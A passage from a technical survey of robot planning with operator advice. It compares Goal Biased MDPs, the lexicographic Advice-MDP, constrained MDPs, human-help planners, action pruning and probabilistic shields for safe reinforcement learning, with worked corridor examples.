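T̂(s, a, w) = T(s, a, f)

All other probabilities stay the same. If a move beside the stairs has a 10% chance of taking the vacuum cleaner onto them, the same move in the new model has a 10% chance of leading to a call for help. A policy that leads to w loses any reward it would have earned afterwards, including the one for the goal.

A desired state receives the same reward as the goal, the state with the highest reward on the map. In an ordinary MDP with a goal reward of 20, a robot could repeatedly step out of the desired cell and back in, collecting 20 every second move. Côté and colleagues prevent this by keeping the robot's old action in the desired state. The advice changes how the robot gets there, but once it arrives it continues as it would have before the advice, normally towards the goal.

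To save time, the planner first finds the states that the advice can affect. For an undesired state f, it traces the current policy backwards from f and collects every state from which that policy might lead the robot to f. All other states keep their actions, because their routes never pass through f and are worth as much as before, while redirecting transitions to w can only make the alternatives worse. For a desired state, the planner collects the states that can reach it and have a lower value. States with a higher value are closer to a goal, so the robot has no reason to turn back from them.

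The savings are large. Côté and colleagues placed one undesired state near the middle of maps of increasing size:

| States on the map | Goal Biased MDP | Recalculating every state |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 second | 9 seconds |
| 200,000 | 16 seconds | over 3 minutes 30 seconds |
| 1,700,000 | under 4 minutes | 2 hours |

On the map with 40,000 states, the planner updated only 8,460. It also needed 54 passes instead of 465, because it updated the states in a helpful order. The savings shrink as the operator adds labels. In a worst-case calculation with 100 states, the method saved about 73% of the work for one label, 59% for two and 46% for three. The savings also shrink when the undesired state is close to the goal, because more routes pass through that state.

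Several desired states cause more problems. The planner handles them in the order the operator entered them, and once it has updated a state for one recommendation, it cannot update that state for the next. In each cell, the policy therefore directs the robot towards only one of the desired states, which may depend on the order of entry. Contradictory recommendations can cause bad policies, but Côté and colleagues report that the result is also sometimes poor because the planner needed to recalculate everything and did not.

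The proof that the other states can keep their actions assumes, "without loss of generality", that no reward is negative. This assumption matters here because the reward in w is fixed at zero, so adding a constant to the other rewards changes how they compare with it. In many MDPs the assumption would be harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy when the process never ends.

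Scoring a route by its length alone can send the robot into the cells it should avoid. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and the goal a reward of 0, so that the shortest route scores highest. Without labels, A scores −4, B −6 and C −10. The operator then marks the puddle in A and the sand in B as undesired, which leaves C as the only acceptable corridor. But w scores 0, and the robot can reach the puddle in at most three moves, for a total of −3 or better. Corridor C scores −10, or −8 if the two desired cells also have a reward of 0. The robot therefore heads for the nearest undesired cell. In the model it ends up in w and calls for help, but in the building it is standing in the puddle or the sand.

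The shortcut can also hide this fault during testing. With negative rewards, redirecting transitions is no longer guaranteed only to make alternatives worse, so states outside the affected set might need new actions too. The planner doesn't recalculate those states, so a robot that starts in one of them still drives sensibly to the goal.

Even with no negative rewards, the label is weaker than the strong constraint Côté and colleagues describe. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 20, moves have no penalty, γ is 0.9, and a four-move route carries a 10% risk of ending on the stairs. The expected discounted reward for this route is 0.9 × 20 × 0.9³, or about 13.1. A safe five-move route has the same value, 20 × 0.9⁴, so the robot will take the risk if the safe route is six moves long. Giving w a negative reward would make the robot more careful, but the designer would again have to choose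 the size of a penalty.

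## Keeping labels as ranked criteria: the Advice-MDP

In a weighted sum, enough loose sand outweighs a cell of acid. The Advice-MDP compares its separate counts in order of importance, so no amount of sand can outweigh the acid. But the planner still has to balance goals against forbidden states, and with the published formula it doesn't always choose the corridor a reader would expect from the colours on the map.

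### Five inputs and three ranks

Vanhée and colleagues propose a model that takes the operator's labels as five inputs: the sets of goal, forbidden, desired and undesired states, and a list of the actions forbidden in each state.

For each set of states, a policy's value is the expected number of visits to those states within the horizon. A 30% chance of passing through one forbidden cell counts as 0.3 visits. The planner keeps the four values in a vector, in the order goal, forbidden, desired, undesired, and makes the forbidden and undesired values negative. So (2, 0, 5, −7) means two goal visits, no forbidden visits, five desired and seven undesired. Vanhée and colleagues rate this above (2, −1, 5, 0), which avoids all seven undesired visits by making one forbidden visit. A weighted sum would give the same ranking only if the weight for forbidden states were more than seven times the weight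 for undesired ones.

The planner compares policies in this order:

1. It excludes every policy that uses a forbidden action.
2. It looks for the best balance between reaching goals and avoiding forbidden states.
3. It looks for the best balance between visiting desired states and avoiding undesired ones.

The desired and undesired labels matter only if policies tie on goals and forbidden states. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only if the first letters are the same.

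The ranking doesn't determine the best balance within a pair. In the three-corridor example, suppose the horizon is 12 actions, the robot stays at the goal once it arrives, and every step there counts as a visit. On route A, the robot then makes nine visits, from its fourth move to its twelfth.

| Route | Goal visits | Forbidden visits | Desired visits | Undesired visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
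| B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If all four criteria count equally, every corridor is on the Pareto front, because each beats the others on something. The front then rules out no corridors, so the model has to rank the criteria.

On goals and forbidden states alone, B beats C because neither has a forbidden cell and B has more goal visits. A and B both remain on the front, and the formal definition accepts either. If the planner treats them as tied and moves on to the desired and undesired labels, it chooses A because A has no sand, so the robot drives through the puddle.

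### How the algorithm chooses an action

Solving a problem with several criteria exactly can take exponential time, so Vanhée and colleagues use a fast approximate algorithm that commits to one action in each state. Their robot plans on a grid of 400 by 400 hexagonal tiles, and they report that a full cycle of sensing, planning and acting takes at most two seconds.

The algorithm first deletes the forbidden actions from the model. It then gives each labelled state a reward on its own criterion: 1 for a goal or desired state, and −1 for a forbidden or undesired one. After that it works backwards from the horizon, as an ordinary planner does, but with four values per state instead of one. In each state, it scores every remaining action by its regret on each criterion c:

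regret(a) = |Q(a) − V*| / (best Q − worst Q)

Q(a) is the value on criterion c if the robot takes action a now and then follows the policy calculated so far. V* is the value a policy would achieve if it pursued criterion c and ignored the other three. Best Q and worst Q are the highest and lowest Q among the actions available in that state. If they are equal, the robot's choice does not affect criterion c, and the regret is zero.

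The algorithm then adds the regret for goals to the regret for forbidden states and picks the action with the lowest sum. If actions tie, it compares their total regrets for desired and undesired states. It stores the four values of the chosen action and moves on to the next state.

Dividing by the range puts the criteria on a common scale, so nobody has to decide how many forbidden visits equal one goal visit. But the regrets of the best and worst actions then always differ by 1, so a difference of fifty forbidden visits counts the same as a 1% chance of a single one.

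The paper's text and its pseudocode differ in two ways. The text describes "ordered weighted regret", which sorts the regrets from largest to smallest and gives the largest the most weight, whereas the pseudocode simply adds the two regrets in each pair. This can change which action is chosen. An action with regrets of 0.9 and 0 has a lower plain sum than one with 0.5 and 0.5, but if the larger regret counts double, the scores are 1.8 and 1.5 and the more balanced action is chosen. The text's definition of value also counts the state the robot is in when the horizon ends, while the pseudocode starts from zero and leaves it out. In the corridors, that lowers the goal visits from 9, 7 and 3 to 8, 6 and 2. Neither difference affects the results below.

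### The formula in the three corridors

The following results come from applying the published formula to the example, assuming a robot that, once it has entered a corridor, can only move forward. They are not observations of the robot that Vanhée and colleagues built.

If every step at the goal counts as a visit, the best route makes six more visits than the worst. B makes two fewer than the best, so its regret for goals is 2/6, or 0.33.

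| Route | Goal regret | Forbidden regret | Sum | Desired regret | Undesired regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes B, across the loose sand. B has the worst possible score on the desired and undesired labels and C has the best, but the planner never compares these scores because B already ranks first on goal visits. A longer horizon doesn't change this, since it adds the same number of goal visits to every route. In effect, four moves outweigh all the desired and undesired labels. Route length isn't one of the five inputs, but it affects the number of goal visits, which is the highest-ranked criterion on which the routes differ.

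If the goal counts only once, all three routes have one goal visit and no regret for goals. A has a regret of 1 for its forbidden cell, while B and C have none. The tie between B and C is broken by the desired and undesired labels, on which C has a regret of 0 and B has a regret of 2, so C is the best route.

Closing a corridor can change the robot's route even if the robot wasn't going to use that corridor. Suppose a collapsed ceiling blocks C, and every step at the goal counts. Only A and B remain, and the range of goal visits shrinks from six to two. B now has the worst value for goals, so its regret rises from 0.33 to 1. A still has a regret of 1 for its forbidden cell. Because the sums tie, the planner compares the desired and undesired labels and chooses A, which has no sand but takes the robot through the puddle.

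If B is closed as well, the robot can either take A or stand still for the whole mission. Taking A has a regret of 0 for goals and 1 for forbidden states, and standing still has the reverse, so the sums tie at 1 however the goal is counted. Neither option involves a desired or undesired cell, so those labels don't break the tie. Whether the robot enters the acid then depends on which of the two equal actions the program happens to select. Adding one cell beyond the puddle would break the tie, sending the robot in if the cell were desired and keeping it out if it were undesired.

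The next table compares these results with the description of the colours, under which the robot should cross red areas only if there is no other way to the goal.

| Open corridors | Description of the colours | Formula, every step at the goal counts | Formula, goal counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | C | B | C |
| A and B | B | A | B |
| A only, or stand still | A | Tie | Tie |

The ties all occur when there are only two options and each is better on one criterion of a pair. The formula then gives one option regrets of 0 and 1 and the other 1 and 0, whatever the distances or dangers. A third option usually breaks the tie, even if nobody wants it. With C closed, adding the option of standing still for the whole mission lowers B's regret for goals to 2/9, and the robot takes B again.

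This may matter less on a real map, where a robot on a hexagonal tile usually has several directions to choose from. Vanhée and colleagues report that in their experiments the algorithm always found the best policy when the robot could avoid undesired and forbidden states. When it had to cross some of them, they call the routes "very satisfactory" because the robot avoided forbidden states as far as possible, then balanced desired and undesired ones fairly cautiously. They don't say how they judged this, or whether the robot ever had to choose between entering a forbidden area and giving up the goal. They call the policies "near-optimal" in their conclusion, but give no bound on how far from optimal a policy can be.

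The robot probably doesn't count every step at the goal either. It looks for a short route through all the goals on the map, and if it counted every step at a goal, it would have no reason to leave the first for the second. But if each goal counted only once, a state in a problem with several goals would have to record which ones the robot had already reached. Nothing would discourage delay either, because the model doesn't count moves. In corridor C, a robot that could turn round could use its two spare moves to go back and forth between the desired cells and raise its count from two to four.

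### Strict orders and slack

A different ranking would match the description of the colours in all three situations. It counts the goal once and ranks it first, forbidden states second, and desired and undesired states last. With every corridor open, all three routes reach the goal, the forbidden cell rules out A, and the desired and undesired labels rank C above B. With C closed, the robot takes B. With only A open, the robot goes through the puddle, because reaching the goal ranks above avoiding forbidden states. An operator who wants the robot to stop at the puddle would need to swap the first two criteria, and could at least see which order was in force.

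This works in the example because every route is certain to reach the goal. If A succeeds with probability 0.99 and B with 0.98, a strict order sends the robot through the puddle to gain one percentage point. The usual remedy is slack, the amount by which a policy may fall short of the best on one criterion and still be considered on the next. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) start with all policies and keep those whose score on the first criterion is within ε₁ of the best. Among these, they keep the ones within ε₂ of the best remaining score on the second criterion, and continue down the list. With a slack of 0.05 on reaching the goal, B stays in the comparison, and A is then eliminated because it crosses the forbidden cell.

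Slack could also be used to specify whether staying off the sand is worth four extra moves, which the labels in the example don't do. Suppose route length ranks below forbidden states and above the desired and undesired labels. With no slack, the robot takes B because it is shorter. With a slack of four moves, C stays in the comparison, and the robot takes it because it has the better labels. Someone still has to choose the slack, but "up to four moves longer" is much easier to judge than the weight of an undesired cell.

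Mouaddib worked on such orders before the Advice-MDP. In 2015, he, Wray and Zilberstein published a lexicographic version of value iteration, the standard algorithm for solving MDPs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) notes that the proof of its convergence assumes some slack on each criterion.

Skalse and colleagues extended the approach to agents that learn by trial and error. Their agent stores a separate table of estimated values for each criterion. In each state, it keeps the actions whose value on the first criterion is within a tolerance τ of the best, then narrows these down by the second criterion. They prove that the agent learns a lexicographically best policy if τ is positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. They acknowledge that this gap is generally unknown in advance. A tolerance that small also absorbs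 only estimation errors and would not permit a longer detour.

With a larger tolerance, losses can add up, because the agent can give up as much as τ at every decision. Skalse and colleagues show that the eventual loss on the first criterion is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 5 when γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.05. If the first criterion is reaching a single goal and can never exceed 1, this bound is too loose to be useful. An operator would probably think of slack as applying to the whole mission, which is very different from allowing the same slack at each step.

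Their experiments show how a strict order can go wrong. The researchers compared three lexicographic agents, which had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise reward second, with methods that set limits on cost. One task was a large grid with a goal region and unsafe squares, where each step had a 10% chance of moving the agent in a random direction. One lexicographic agent was the safest of all but earned no reward, roughly like a robot that stays still. The other two earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the cost-limiting methods.

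In another task, the agent drove a car through a busy intersection, with a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. No method avoided collisions much better than an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic agents still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since an agent that can't improve on the first criterion at least improves on the second. That is reasonable if the first criterion is a preference, but if it stands for a forbidden area, an operator would probably rather have the car stop.

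Setting a threshold, beyond which further improvement on a criterion no longer counts, causes further problems. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the few earlier methods for learning with ranked, thresholded criteria were rules of thumb without guarantees, and that agents using them sometimes failed to reach the goal. The usual backwards calculation of values relies on the Bellman equation, which does not apply to these methods. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes that often help and a new algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

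### The case against a single reward

Vanhée and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the criteria separate. First, separate criteria can be combined in ways other than adding them up. For example, losing three wheels is much more than three times as bad as losing one, and the first undesired cell might matter more than the next few. A single reward could represent this only with extra state variables. Second, separate criteria are simpler for operators, who could use a slider to balance seeking desired states against avoiding undesired ones. Third, a designer can add new types of advice, such as "can be pushed" for a box, without reworking the whole reward.

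The first reason doesn't support the Advice-MDP as published. Its value for undesired states is an expected number of visits, so the third visit counts as much as the first. The plain sum of regrets doesn't change that, though ordered weighted regret would add some curvature across criteria. Vanhée and colleagues also object that a single reward leads to trades such as three undesired cells for one desired cell. Their own formula leads to similar trades within each pair. In the corridors, desired visits range from 0 to 2 and undesired visits from 0 to 3, so one desired visit offsets one and a half undesired ones. The rate would be different on another map, and the operator wouldn't see it in either case.

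On a fixed map, a weighted sum can often reproduce a strict ranking of criteria. If the planner considers only deterministic policies, and the map and horizon are finite, it has a finite number of policies to compare. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference between any two of them on the higher criterion, and M the largest difference on the lower one. If the weight on the higher criterion is greater than M/δ, no gain on the lower criterion can make up for a loss on the higher one, so the weighted sum orders the policies as the ranking does.

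Suppose avoiding forbidden cells ranks above the number of desired visits minus undesired ones. With a horizon of 12, the robot makes at most 13 visits, including its starting cell, so the lower-ranked score lies between −13 and 13 and M is at most 26. If every move succeeds, δ is 1, and a weight of 27 on forbidden visits is enough. If moves can fail, two policies might differ by only 0.001 expected forbidden visits, and the weight would have to exceed 26,000. An ordinary planner can still use a weight that large, though it is awkward.

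The result above doesn't hold when policies can choose actions at random, because there is then no smallest difference δ. A robot could enter the puddle with any probability p, however small, so no finite weight is large enough: for each one there is a p so small that the expected penalty is less than the benefit of a shorter route. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no single reward can match a lexicographic order over all policies, including random ones, unless the criteria are trivial, equivalent or exact opposites of each other.

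Skalse and Abate also find that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some single reward. So a single reward can reproduce the best policy but not the full ranking below it. They care about the full ranking because a planner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. Their reason applies in part to the Advice-MDP, since its algorithm is approximate, though it doesn't include random choices.

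Some tasks cannot be expressed by any single reward, even when the agent never acts at random. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some reward makes exactly those policies optimal. No reward does this for the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Another example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same action in both states. The researchers then generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward.

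*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) disputes another of their counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The paper treats these policies as interchangeable because they lead to the same outcomes. This objection doesn't apply to the two-state example, which doesn't depend on an unreachable state.

But these results don't favour the Advice-MDP, because its values are also sums over individual states. An operator cannot use coloured cells to tell a robot to keep going in whichever direction it started. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a vector of rewards that characterises it. There, a designer can choose rewards to suit the task, while the Advice-MDP can only use visits to the cells the operator has marked.

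Pass-or-fail rules have the opposite weakness. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers linear temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events. When outcomes don't depend on chance, a rule in this language can only sort policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it cannot rank three corridors from best to worst, which a sum of rewards can do easily.

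Ranks have a clearer advantage when the map changes. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them. They also give an efficient method for finding a shared reward if one exists, but the designer has to know the environments beforehand. Shakerinava and colleagues, whose theory covers preferences that hold in any environment, likewise concede that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. An operator's labels stay on the map while the robot discovers new obstacles and people add new marks. Each change can alter M and δ, so a weight that used to reproduce the ranking may become too small, while the ranking itself needs no adjustment.

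Ranking the labels probably also makes the system easier to use, but Vanhée and colleagues argue for this and did not test it. No system in their robot trial combined the same labels in a weighted sum, so the trial cannot show whether ranking them helps.

### When a ranking matches what the operator means

Shakerinava and colleagues ask which preferences require a ranking. They start from expected utility theory, in which a person whose choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the average of a single number. One of these axioms, continuity, requires that for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the single number becomes a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order.

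To get a list of exactly two numbers, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call "Safety First". Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. The agent then compares options first by the probability of staying safe, and by expected reward only if those probabilities are equal. They prove that if every criterion is discounted, some policy without random choices is best from every starting state, as in an ordinary MDP. When a planner instead maximises one quantity under limits on others, the best policy may have to choose at random or depend on where the agent starts.

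Their first number is a probability, while the Advice-MDP counts expected visits. Suppose one route has a 60% chance of a single step in acid, and another has a 30% chance of three steps in it. The expected forbidden visits are 0.6 and 0.9, so the first route is safer under the Advice-MDP. But if one step is enough to destroy the robot, the first route is twice as dangerous. Counting visits makes more sense for places where someone might spot the robot, since every extra step there adds to the risk.

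The axiom also suggests asking an operator who has marked a puddle as forbidden whether they would accept a one-in-a-million chance of the robot sliding into it to avoid an hour-long detour. If they would, a large but finite penalty can represent their preferences. A strict ranking with forbidden states first would send the robot on the detour every time. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a lexicographic order is appropriate only where people refuse all such trades, and that this may be uncommon in practice.

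## Restricting actions when outcomes are uncertain

A planner can remove a forbidden action from the robot's choices, but the robot can still enter a forbidden state by accident. Suppose a route has five moves beside a forbidden cell, and each move has a 2% chance of ending in that cell. The robot gets past safely with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so it has a 9.6% chance of entering the cell. The label on the map doesn't include a risk limit, so the operator has to set one separately. The robot may take this route if the limit is 10%, but not if it is 5%.

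### What "forbidden" could mean

Let N be the number of steps the robot spends in forbidden states during a mission. The label could then stand for any of these criteria:

- No risk: Pr(N ≥ 1) = 0. The planner excludes every action that might lead to a forbidden state, as well as any action after which the robot might be unable to avoid one.
- Limited probability: Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ p.
- Limited count: E[N] ≤ d, where E[N] is the expected value of N.
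- Fewest entries first: the planner minimises E[N] and uses the reward only to choose between policies that tie.

The Advice-MDP also uses E[N], but ranks it level with reaching goals.

An MDP with a limit on probability or count is called a constrained MDP. The planner looks for the highest-reward policy that stays within the limit. A policy can meet one kind of limit but not the other, since the count also depends on how long the robot stays. If the robot needs three steps to drive out after each slip, the expected count on the route above is 0.3, but the chance of at least one entry is still 9.6%.

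Suppose there is also a longer detour with no risk. The table shows what the robot does under four of these rules. In one case, it starts on the risky stretch, with two moves behind it and three ahead, and the ice is so slippery that even standing still carries a 2% risk per step.

| Rule | Detour open | Detour closed | Starts on the ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | Detour | Stays where it is | No permitted action |
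| Probability at most 5% | Detour | Stays where it is | Goes back (4.0% risk) |
| Probability at most 10% | Risky route | Risky route | Goes on (5.9% risk) |
| Fewest entries first | Detour | Stays where it is | Goes back |

As long as standing still is safe, even the strictest rule leaves the robot at least one permitted action, although it may never reach the goal. On the ice, the no-risk rule excludes every policy, and so would a limit of 3%. Ranking policies first by their number of entries always leaves at least one, because some policy must have the fewest.

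A 5% limit is also less strict than it looks if the planner may choose between plans at random. It could send the robot along the risky route 52% of the time and keep it at home otherwise, for an overall risk of 5%. An operator who set the limit for a single mission would probably not accept this.

To find out whether a limit can be met at all, the planner calculates the lowest possible risk β(s) from each state. It is 1 in a forbidden state, and everywhere else

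β(s) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · β(s′)

If β at the starting state is above p, even the safest policy breaks the limit. The problem in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) then has no solution, and the designer has to decide what the robot should do instead.

When no action is safe enough, the robot could stop, ask for help or take the least bad option. Stopping is sensible on dry ground but doesn't help on ice. The robot of Côté and colleagues asks for help once it has entered an undesired state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the third approach, allowing any action whose safety is within a margin κ (kappa) of the safest one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents that learn from existing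 records, has a similar rule. This keeps the robot moving, but an operator who set a 3% limit would presumably want to know that the robot is now taking a 4% risk.

### Dead ends and calls for help

A dead end is a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal, such as when a puddle of acid destroys a robot. People may forbid states that are not dead ends, such as places where someone might see the robot, and may leave some dead ends unlabelled, such as when a door locks behind the robot.

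Andrés Franch (2018), in *Human-Help in Automated Planning Under Uncertainty*, calls a policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1. If dead ends are unavoidable, every policy is improper, and the usual aim of minimising expected cost can't distinguish between them. Suppose each move costs 1 until the robot reaches the goal. A robot stuck in a dead end then runs up an infinite cost, so a policy with a 1% chance of getting stuck has the same infinite expected cost as one with a 99% chance.

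One solution is to first maximise the probability of reaching the goal, then minimise the number of moves. If the risky route takes 8 moves and the safe detour 30, the robot takes the detour, but it would still do so if the detour took 3,000. Another solution is to add a finite penalty of D moves for a dead end. The risky route then counts as about 8 + 0.096 × D moves, so the robot takes the detour only if D is above roughly 230. To set D, the designer must again decide how many moves a robot is worth.

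Andrés Franch adds a person to the model. His planners can include human actions, which change the world. In problems where the robot can't observe everything, they can also include human observations, which supply missing information. For the unidentified puddle, an observation might be enough. The planner works out in advance where the robot should ask, so it can ask before making a risky move.

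Because people's time is scarce, the planner has to keep these requests to a minimum, and Andrés Franch proposes two criteria for problems with known probabilities. One minimises the probability that the robot needs any human action, and the other minimises the expected number of human actions. Suppose policy A has a 50% chance of needing one action and policy B has a 20% chance of needing three. Policy B is less likely to need human action (0.2 against 0.5), but its expected number of actions is higher (0.6 against 0.5). The probability matters more if every request means calling someone away from other work, whereas the number of actions probably matters more if the person is already at a desk.

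The planner can efficiently compute the best policy under either criterion by giving human actions a high cost or adding a penalty for using them. In tests on problems with dead ends, the largest of which had more than 3 × 10¹⁸ states, every policy used human help only where necessary. A policy that relies on human help is proper only if the person answers.

### Blocking a learner's actions

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes action pruning, in which a program between a learning agent and its surroundings can block dangerous actions so that the agent never carries out even one. In the paper's example, the agent crosses a grid with pits of lava. If it tries to step into one, the program keeps it where it is and gives it a reward of −200 or lower, compared with +1 for reaching the goal. The program also stores the state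 and action so that it can block the same step next time without human help. Once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action, the person supervising it can stop watching.

The agent is guaranteed never to carry out an action on the list of forbidden actions. This guarantee holds for any learning algorithm and doesn't require transition probabilities, but the list has to contain the right actions. For example, a person can stop a slow car just before it hits something, but has to step in much earlier if the car is fast. When there are too many states to list, a classifier trained on the person's decisions has to recognise dangerous actions in situations the person never saw, and missing even one can cause a catastrophe.

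Abel and colleagues also consider a person whose rating of each action is off by at most β (here an error, not the lowest possible risk). The program keeps every action rated within 2β of the person's highest rating. It never removes the truly best action, because the person can underrate that action and overrate another by at most β each. By the same reasoning, any action it keeps is at most 4β worse than the truly best one. Abel and colleagues state the 4β bound for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one decision. An agent that loses 4β at every step can lose up to 4β/(1 − γ) in total, which is 400β when γ = 0.99.

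The researchers tested pruning with a program in place of the person. In Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, they added a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. After 400,000 actions, an agent without pruning was performing almost as well as one with it, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse because it had learned about the speed limit by breaking it. In a taxi simulation, the program stopped the agent from dropping passengers off anywhere except their destination. This helped both learning algorithms they tried, one of them greatly.

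With pruning, an agent cannot discover that a ban is mistaken. It never carries out the blocked action and gets no signal that a person intervened, so it cannot tell a wrongly forbidden doorway from a wall that carries a penalty.

### Shields computed from a safety rule

A shield blocks dangerous actions automatically, so nobody has to catch each one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield from a safety rule written in temporal logic and an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model of everything that might happen. The calculation treats the environment as an opponent and finds the states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent within those states.

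Their water tank example shows why the shield has to look ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay open for three seconds once opened. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. Similarly, a robot may have to avoid an unlabelled slope because it could not stop before the forbidden cell at the bottom.

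A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. With the second method, the shield has to stay on after training because the agent may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions. With both methods, the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation according to the abstraction, and it always leaves at least one action available if the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe.

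Alshiekh and colleagues report good results in simulation. On two small grids, only the agents without a shield received negative rewards. A simulated car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. Each shield for the grids, the car and a simulated water tank took at most two seconds to compute.

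These guarantees depend on the abstraction. If the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, the calculation counts this as a win for the agent, and the guarantees no longer hold. A shield built from an operator's map has the same weakness. It lets the robot drive into a puddle that nobody marked, and if someone marks a harmless doorway by mistake, the robot cannot go through it, however long it trains.

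### Shields that allow some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that carries even a tiny chance of a violation. If every move can go slightly wrong, that may be most of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) relaxes this with a δ-shield (delta), which allows an action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ risk of the safest action in s

The shield allows only the safest actions at δ = 1 and blocks nothing at δ = 0. At δ = 0.5, the agent may choose an action up to twice as risky as the safest one. But if the safest action has no risk, any δ above zero blocks every risky alternative.

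Small risks add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to two optional shortcuts followed by an unavoidable step, each with a 10% chance of disaster. The total risk is 10% with no shortcut, 19% with one and 27.1% with both. Under a limit of 20%, the agent may take either shortcut but not both, so whether it may take the second depends on whether it took the first. A δ-shield uses only the current state and can allow both.

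Looking a fixed number of moves ahead has a similar problem. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* normally allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 5% and h is 2. On the route with five risky moves, the shield calculates a risk of at most 4% each time and allows every move, although the risk over the whole route is 9.6%. A very long horizon doesn't solve this either, because a robot that patrols beside the puddle indefinitely will almost certainly slip in at some point. A limit on total risk therefore makes sense only for a mission of a set length.

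Heck and colleagues prove that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose the robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a safe action and a disastrous one. If the limit on the risk of disaster is 50%, a policy may take the disastrous action in one room as long as it would take the safe action in the other. The shield has information only about the room the robot is in, not about what the policy would have done in the other. If it allows the disastrous action in both rooms, the total risk can reach 100%, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a policy that respects the limit. They prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is some MDP in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave all safe policies unchanged. With a limit of exactly zero, a classical shield does both.

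A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the other room. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as careful as possible there. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let an unsafe one through, and in the experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst. It enforces the limit, but in the experiments it allowed the same actions as a classical shield, so tolerating some risk gave the agent no extra freedom. Heck and colleagues also build shields gradually from records of what agents have tried, allowing another action only if the total risk stays within the limit. These shields were safe and considerably more permissive, although they can need large sets of records.

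Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring more information from the agent. Their agent has a risk allowance, and with each action it declares its allowance for each possible next state. The average of these allowances can't exceed the current one, and each must be at least the minimum risk from its state. In the two-room example, the agent would have to declare in advance in which room it will allow more risk.

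Suppose the robot has an allowance of 10% on the route with five risky moves. The first move uses 2 percentage points, and if it succeeds, the remaining allowance is (0.10 − 0.02)/0.98, or 8.2%. The other four moves need 7.8%, so the shield permits the first move. With an initial allowance of 5%, only 3.1% would be left after the first move, so the shield blocks the route at the start, when the robot can still turn back.

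The method guarantees that total risk stays within the limit both during and after training. It kept to limits between 0.1% and 5% in six simulated environments, one with more than 100,000 states. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two established methods that steer a learner towards such limits during training, also seemed to learn the limits, but neither earned good rewards in every environment. The shielded agent usually learned a little more slowly than one with no limit, and much more slowly when it had to find a way round lava. The main requirement is a model of the probabilities that matter for safety, but an operator can't supply those probabilities for a puddle of unknown liquid.

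The two other 2026 papers assume less knowledge and use data to give each transition probability a range instead of an exact value. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding* then judges each action by its worst case within those ranges. This protects the robot when there is little data on how often it slips, but not when a dangerous cell has no label.

### Mixing in an adviser's probabilities

Policy shaping lets an adviser influence a learner's choices directly. The adviser gives each action a probability, and the agent multiplies these by its own and rescales the results to add up to 1. In *The Actor-Advisor*, the chance of choosing action a in state s is

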